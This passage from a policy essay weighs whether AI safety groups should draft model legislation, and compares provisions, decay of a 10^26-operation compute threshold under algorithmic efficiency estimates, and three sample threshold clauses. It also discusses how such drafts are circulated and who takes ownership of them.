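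This is a good answer where legislators are willing to give an agency that power, but often they aren't. Under Anthropic's draft, for example, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

Drafters can also entrench a poorly supported figure. California's figure of 50 deaths or injuries spread to five later texts without a published reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, and Green-Lowe suspects the number came from an 1868 declaration on exploding projectiles. Drafters can reduce this risk by giving the reason beside each figure or admitting that there is none.

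A published text also gives opponents something to attack. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, warned that if even California could not sign a modest safety bill, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for such bills was weak. Green-Lowe thought that companies would oppose any serious bill whenever it appeared, so delay would gain nothing. Later events mostly support Green-Lowe, since California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and two more states followed. But SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, so the first defeat may have weakened the eventual law as well as delaying it.

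Association with one party might do more damage. Some advocates think their work with the Biden administration turned Republicans against ideas on which they had previously had no view. Green-Lowe advised endorsing only bills with cosponsors from both parties. President Trump repealed Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Obernolte, a Republican, used the order's figure of 10^26 in both of his bills, and few people seem to have minded where it came from.

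Drafting takes up the time of the few people who know legislators. Green-Lowe says every AI safety advocacy group was missing useful meetings with politicians because it had too few staff. According to LawAI, Obernolte tried for months to get a Democrat to join a bill overriding state laws before Trahan agreed. Trahan's stated reason was the announcement of what the AI model Mythos could do in cyberattacks, an event drafters could not have brought about. But a clause gives a group something concrete to ask about in a meeting. The Center for AI Policy learned NIST's view by talking to NIST employees.

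A group with little drafting experience can still write a useful bill, because Congress has its own lawyers to tidy the form. Green-Lowe recommended a $50 textbook, borrowed templates and a language model to check the result, and AI models can now write a passable statute in minutes. But newcomers still don't know which office would accept a task or which phrase would lose a vote. Inexperience is a bigger problem for treaties, because outside drafters have no equivalent of Congress's lawyers, and a poor clause on when a treaty takes effect can ruin an otherwise careful text. A group without former diplomats should probably not write a treaty alone.

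### Provision by provision

The arguments on both sides are stronger for some clauses than for others. A ready text is most likely to help when people outside government have the expertise, the facts will stay the same for two years, and the clause does not create clear winners and losers among the parties.

| Provision | Expertise outside government? | Facts hold for two years? | Divides gains and losses? | Does a ready text help? |
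|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of risk and harm | Yes | Mostly, since they describe harm rather than methods | Little in a reporting law, a lot if they limit the power to stop a model | Yes, with reasons for each figure |
| Compute or capability threshold | Yes, much of it inside companies | No | Yes, it decides which companies are covered | Only with a way to revise it |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Mostly | Little, since large developers face similar costs | Yes, more than any other clause |
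| Audits and verification | Yes | No for the tests, yes for the rules on auditors | Some in a bill, a lot in a treaty | Partly: draft the rules on auditors first |
| Governing body and its votes | Little | Yes | Yes, it decides who has control | Options help more than one text |
| Penalties | Little | Yes | Yes | Little, because legislators bargain over the sums |
| Entry into force | Some, on how long preparation takes | Yes | Little in a bill, a lot in a treaty | In a bill, yes; in a treaty, it can do harm |

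Incident reporting is the best candidate for a detailed provision now, partly because events in the summer of 2026 exposed the gap in SB 53's injury-based definition. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the definition of a critical safety incident among the provisions that the Great American AI Act's drafters changed from the state laws. A group that had published a definition based on what the model did, rather than on injuries, could have offered it to several legislatures at once.

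Nobody can yet write a reliable test for every severe risk, but outside groups can already write rules on who licenses an auditor, who pays and how quickly the auditor must report a danger, because these rules do not depend on the science. Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft was about these rules.

A bill's provisions on entry into force can also say when duties end. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the Great American AI Act's transparency and audit duties and its limits on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes Congress reconsider outdated rules, but it also lets companies end good ones by blocking renewal.

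### A compute threshold after two years

The state laws and both federal bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Suppose training methods improve so that each year a developer needs only 1/g as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability. After n years, a training run of C operations produces a model that would have needed C × gⁿ operations at the start.

The research group Epoch AI gives a current estimate of g. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. After two years at the best guess, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be as capable as one that would originally have needed

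10^26 × 10² = 10^28.

The same threshold therefore leaves out models that perform as if they had been trained with 100 times more computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain is equivalent to nearly three years of growth in training runs. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24.

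Other estimates differ widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found gains of 2 to 6 times a year.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, from 231 language models, that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.
- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times in six years.
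- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers reach a level that somebody else has already reached.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over two years | What 10^26 operations are then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | about 1.9× | 3.5× | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 4–36× | 4 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^27 |
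| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× | 7× | 7 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100× | 10^28 |
| Epoch AI, top of range | 50× | 2,500× | 2.5 × 10^29 |
| MIRI | about 60× | over 3,000× | over 3 × 10^29 |

MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft agreement, wants a very low limit on computing, and its figure depends on subjective weights. But the figure does measure what matters for a threshold, which is how little computing a second developer would need to copy a dangerous capability. Patel and Han's figure is probably too low because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

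All of these calculations assume a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from methods that work better at larger scale. If so, a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold would get less than the full hundredfold. The rate may also have jumped. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since early 2026 OpenAI's models have improved at predicting unseen code about seven times faster than before. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the jump to two years of delayed research arriving at once. Bigger training runs would also produce some of the jump, so its size does not translate directly into a value of g.

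### The same clause in three forms

A drafter could write the threshold as a fixed number:

> A covered model is an AI model that a developer has trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting all later training.

The second version has a scheduled revision:

> A covered model is an AI model that a developer has trained with more operations than the current threshold, counting all later training. The threshold starts at 10^26 operations. Every six months, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall reset it to the number of operations then needed to match a model that took 10^26 when this Act took effect. If the Center misses a deadline, the threshold falls to one-third of its last value.

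The third uses a capability test:

> A covered model is an AI model that reaches the level set by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in tests that the Center publishes and reviews every six months. A developer shall run these tests before using a model for anything else.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an office in the Commerce Department that already works with AI companies voluntarily.

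| | Fixed number | Number with scheduled revision | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold after two years, at a tenfold yearly gain | 10^26, which is 100 times too high | About 10^24 | Depends on the tests |
| When a developer knows it is covered | Before training | Before training | After training |
| What the agency must do | Nothing | Estimate efficiency, or let the default apply | Build tests that developers cannot game |
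| Main weakness | Misses efficient models | May cover models that have become ordinary | Starts late and needs expert staff |

The default cut in the second version is there in case the agency is slow, short of money or under pressure to do nothing. Four missed deadlines would lower the threshold to 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24. If efficiency had only doubled each year, this would be 20 times too strict, a bigger error than leaving the threshold unchanged. If efficiency had risen fiftyfold each year, the threshold would be 31 times too loose, compared with 2,500 times if it had been left unchanged. A threshold that is too strict would probably do less harm than one that is too loose, particularly if the law also has a revenue test. The law firm McGuireWoods expected the Great American AI Act's main duties to affect only a few companies, because they applied to developers with more than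 $500 million in annual revenue.

The second version keeps the capability threshold where it was when the law took effect. That is right if the worry is a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, which is just as harmful when more companies can provide it. If the aim is to watch only the most advanced models, the threshold should instead rise as training runs grow. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have had this second aim, since they let an official raise the figure but never lower it. A drafter has to choose between these aims before setting the threshold.

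A capability test would come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but nobody has agreed on one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found the measure useful but saw two obvious problems. It misses everything developers add after pretraining, and companies process text differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

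A limit based on a model's loss can miss differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica reports the company's concern that such a limit would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

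The numerical threshold with scheduled revision is probably the best version for a group to offer now. Companies can tell in advance whether it covers them, and it still works if the agency does nothing. The drafters could also let the agency designate a model by its test results, so that the capability test could replace the threshold once good tests exist.

### Form, circulation and ownership

For a US bill, a set of separate clauses looks more useful than a complete text. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft act incorporated provisions from several earlier bipartisan bills, including text that gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law. Sponsors can adopt a clause like that without accepting the rest of a group's plan, provided the clause has its own definitions. Groups should still write a full version for their own use, because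 drafters notice missing exceptions and mismatched definitions only when they read the clauses together.

Each clause should have a note giving its reason, its precedent and how confident the drafters are in it. Anthropic's June paper included a similar caveat, that the field was young and that the company was more confident about some parts of its framework than others. For a treaty, annotated elements are the safer choice, as with Article 36's outline for the nuclear ban.

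Groups sometimes have to keep drafts private to take part. A group that insisted on openness could not have commented on the senators' unpublished draft in September 2026. A group has more to gain from publishing its own model text, because readers can catch mistakes early and other legislatures can find it. Anthropic's private circulation went badly mainly because the draft was weaker than what the company had recommended in public, so the leak seemed to reveal a position it had hidden. A group that shares a clause privately should be ready to defend its wording in public if it leaks.

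A bill needs a legislator's name on it, and legislators want the credit. Safety groups don't have the American Law Institute's prestige, so their names would add little to a bill and might give opponents a target. The notes are a better place for their names, and anyone who asks can then find out who wrote the clause. Experience in California suggests that open sponsorship does a bill little harm.

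Safety groups would find it hard to agree on one complete draft because they have different funders, principles and interests. Members of Congress also want different things. Semafor reported that while the three senators negotiated a bill that business might accept, Bernie Sanders was planning one to ban superintelligence. The groups could agree on a single wording for incident reports and auditors' independence, where they differ little. For the threshold, they could publish two or three versions and work out the effects of each. On whether federal law should override state law, they could list the options and say which groups support each.
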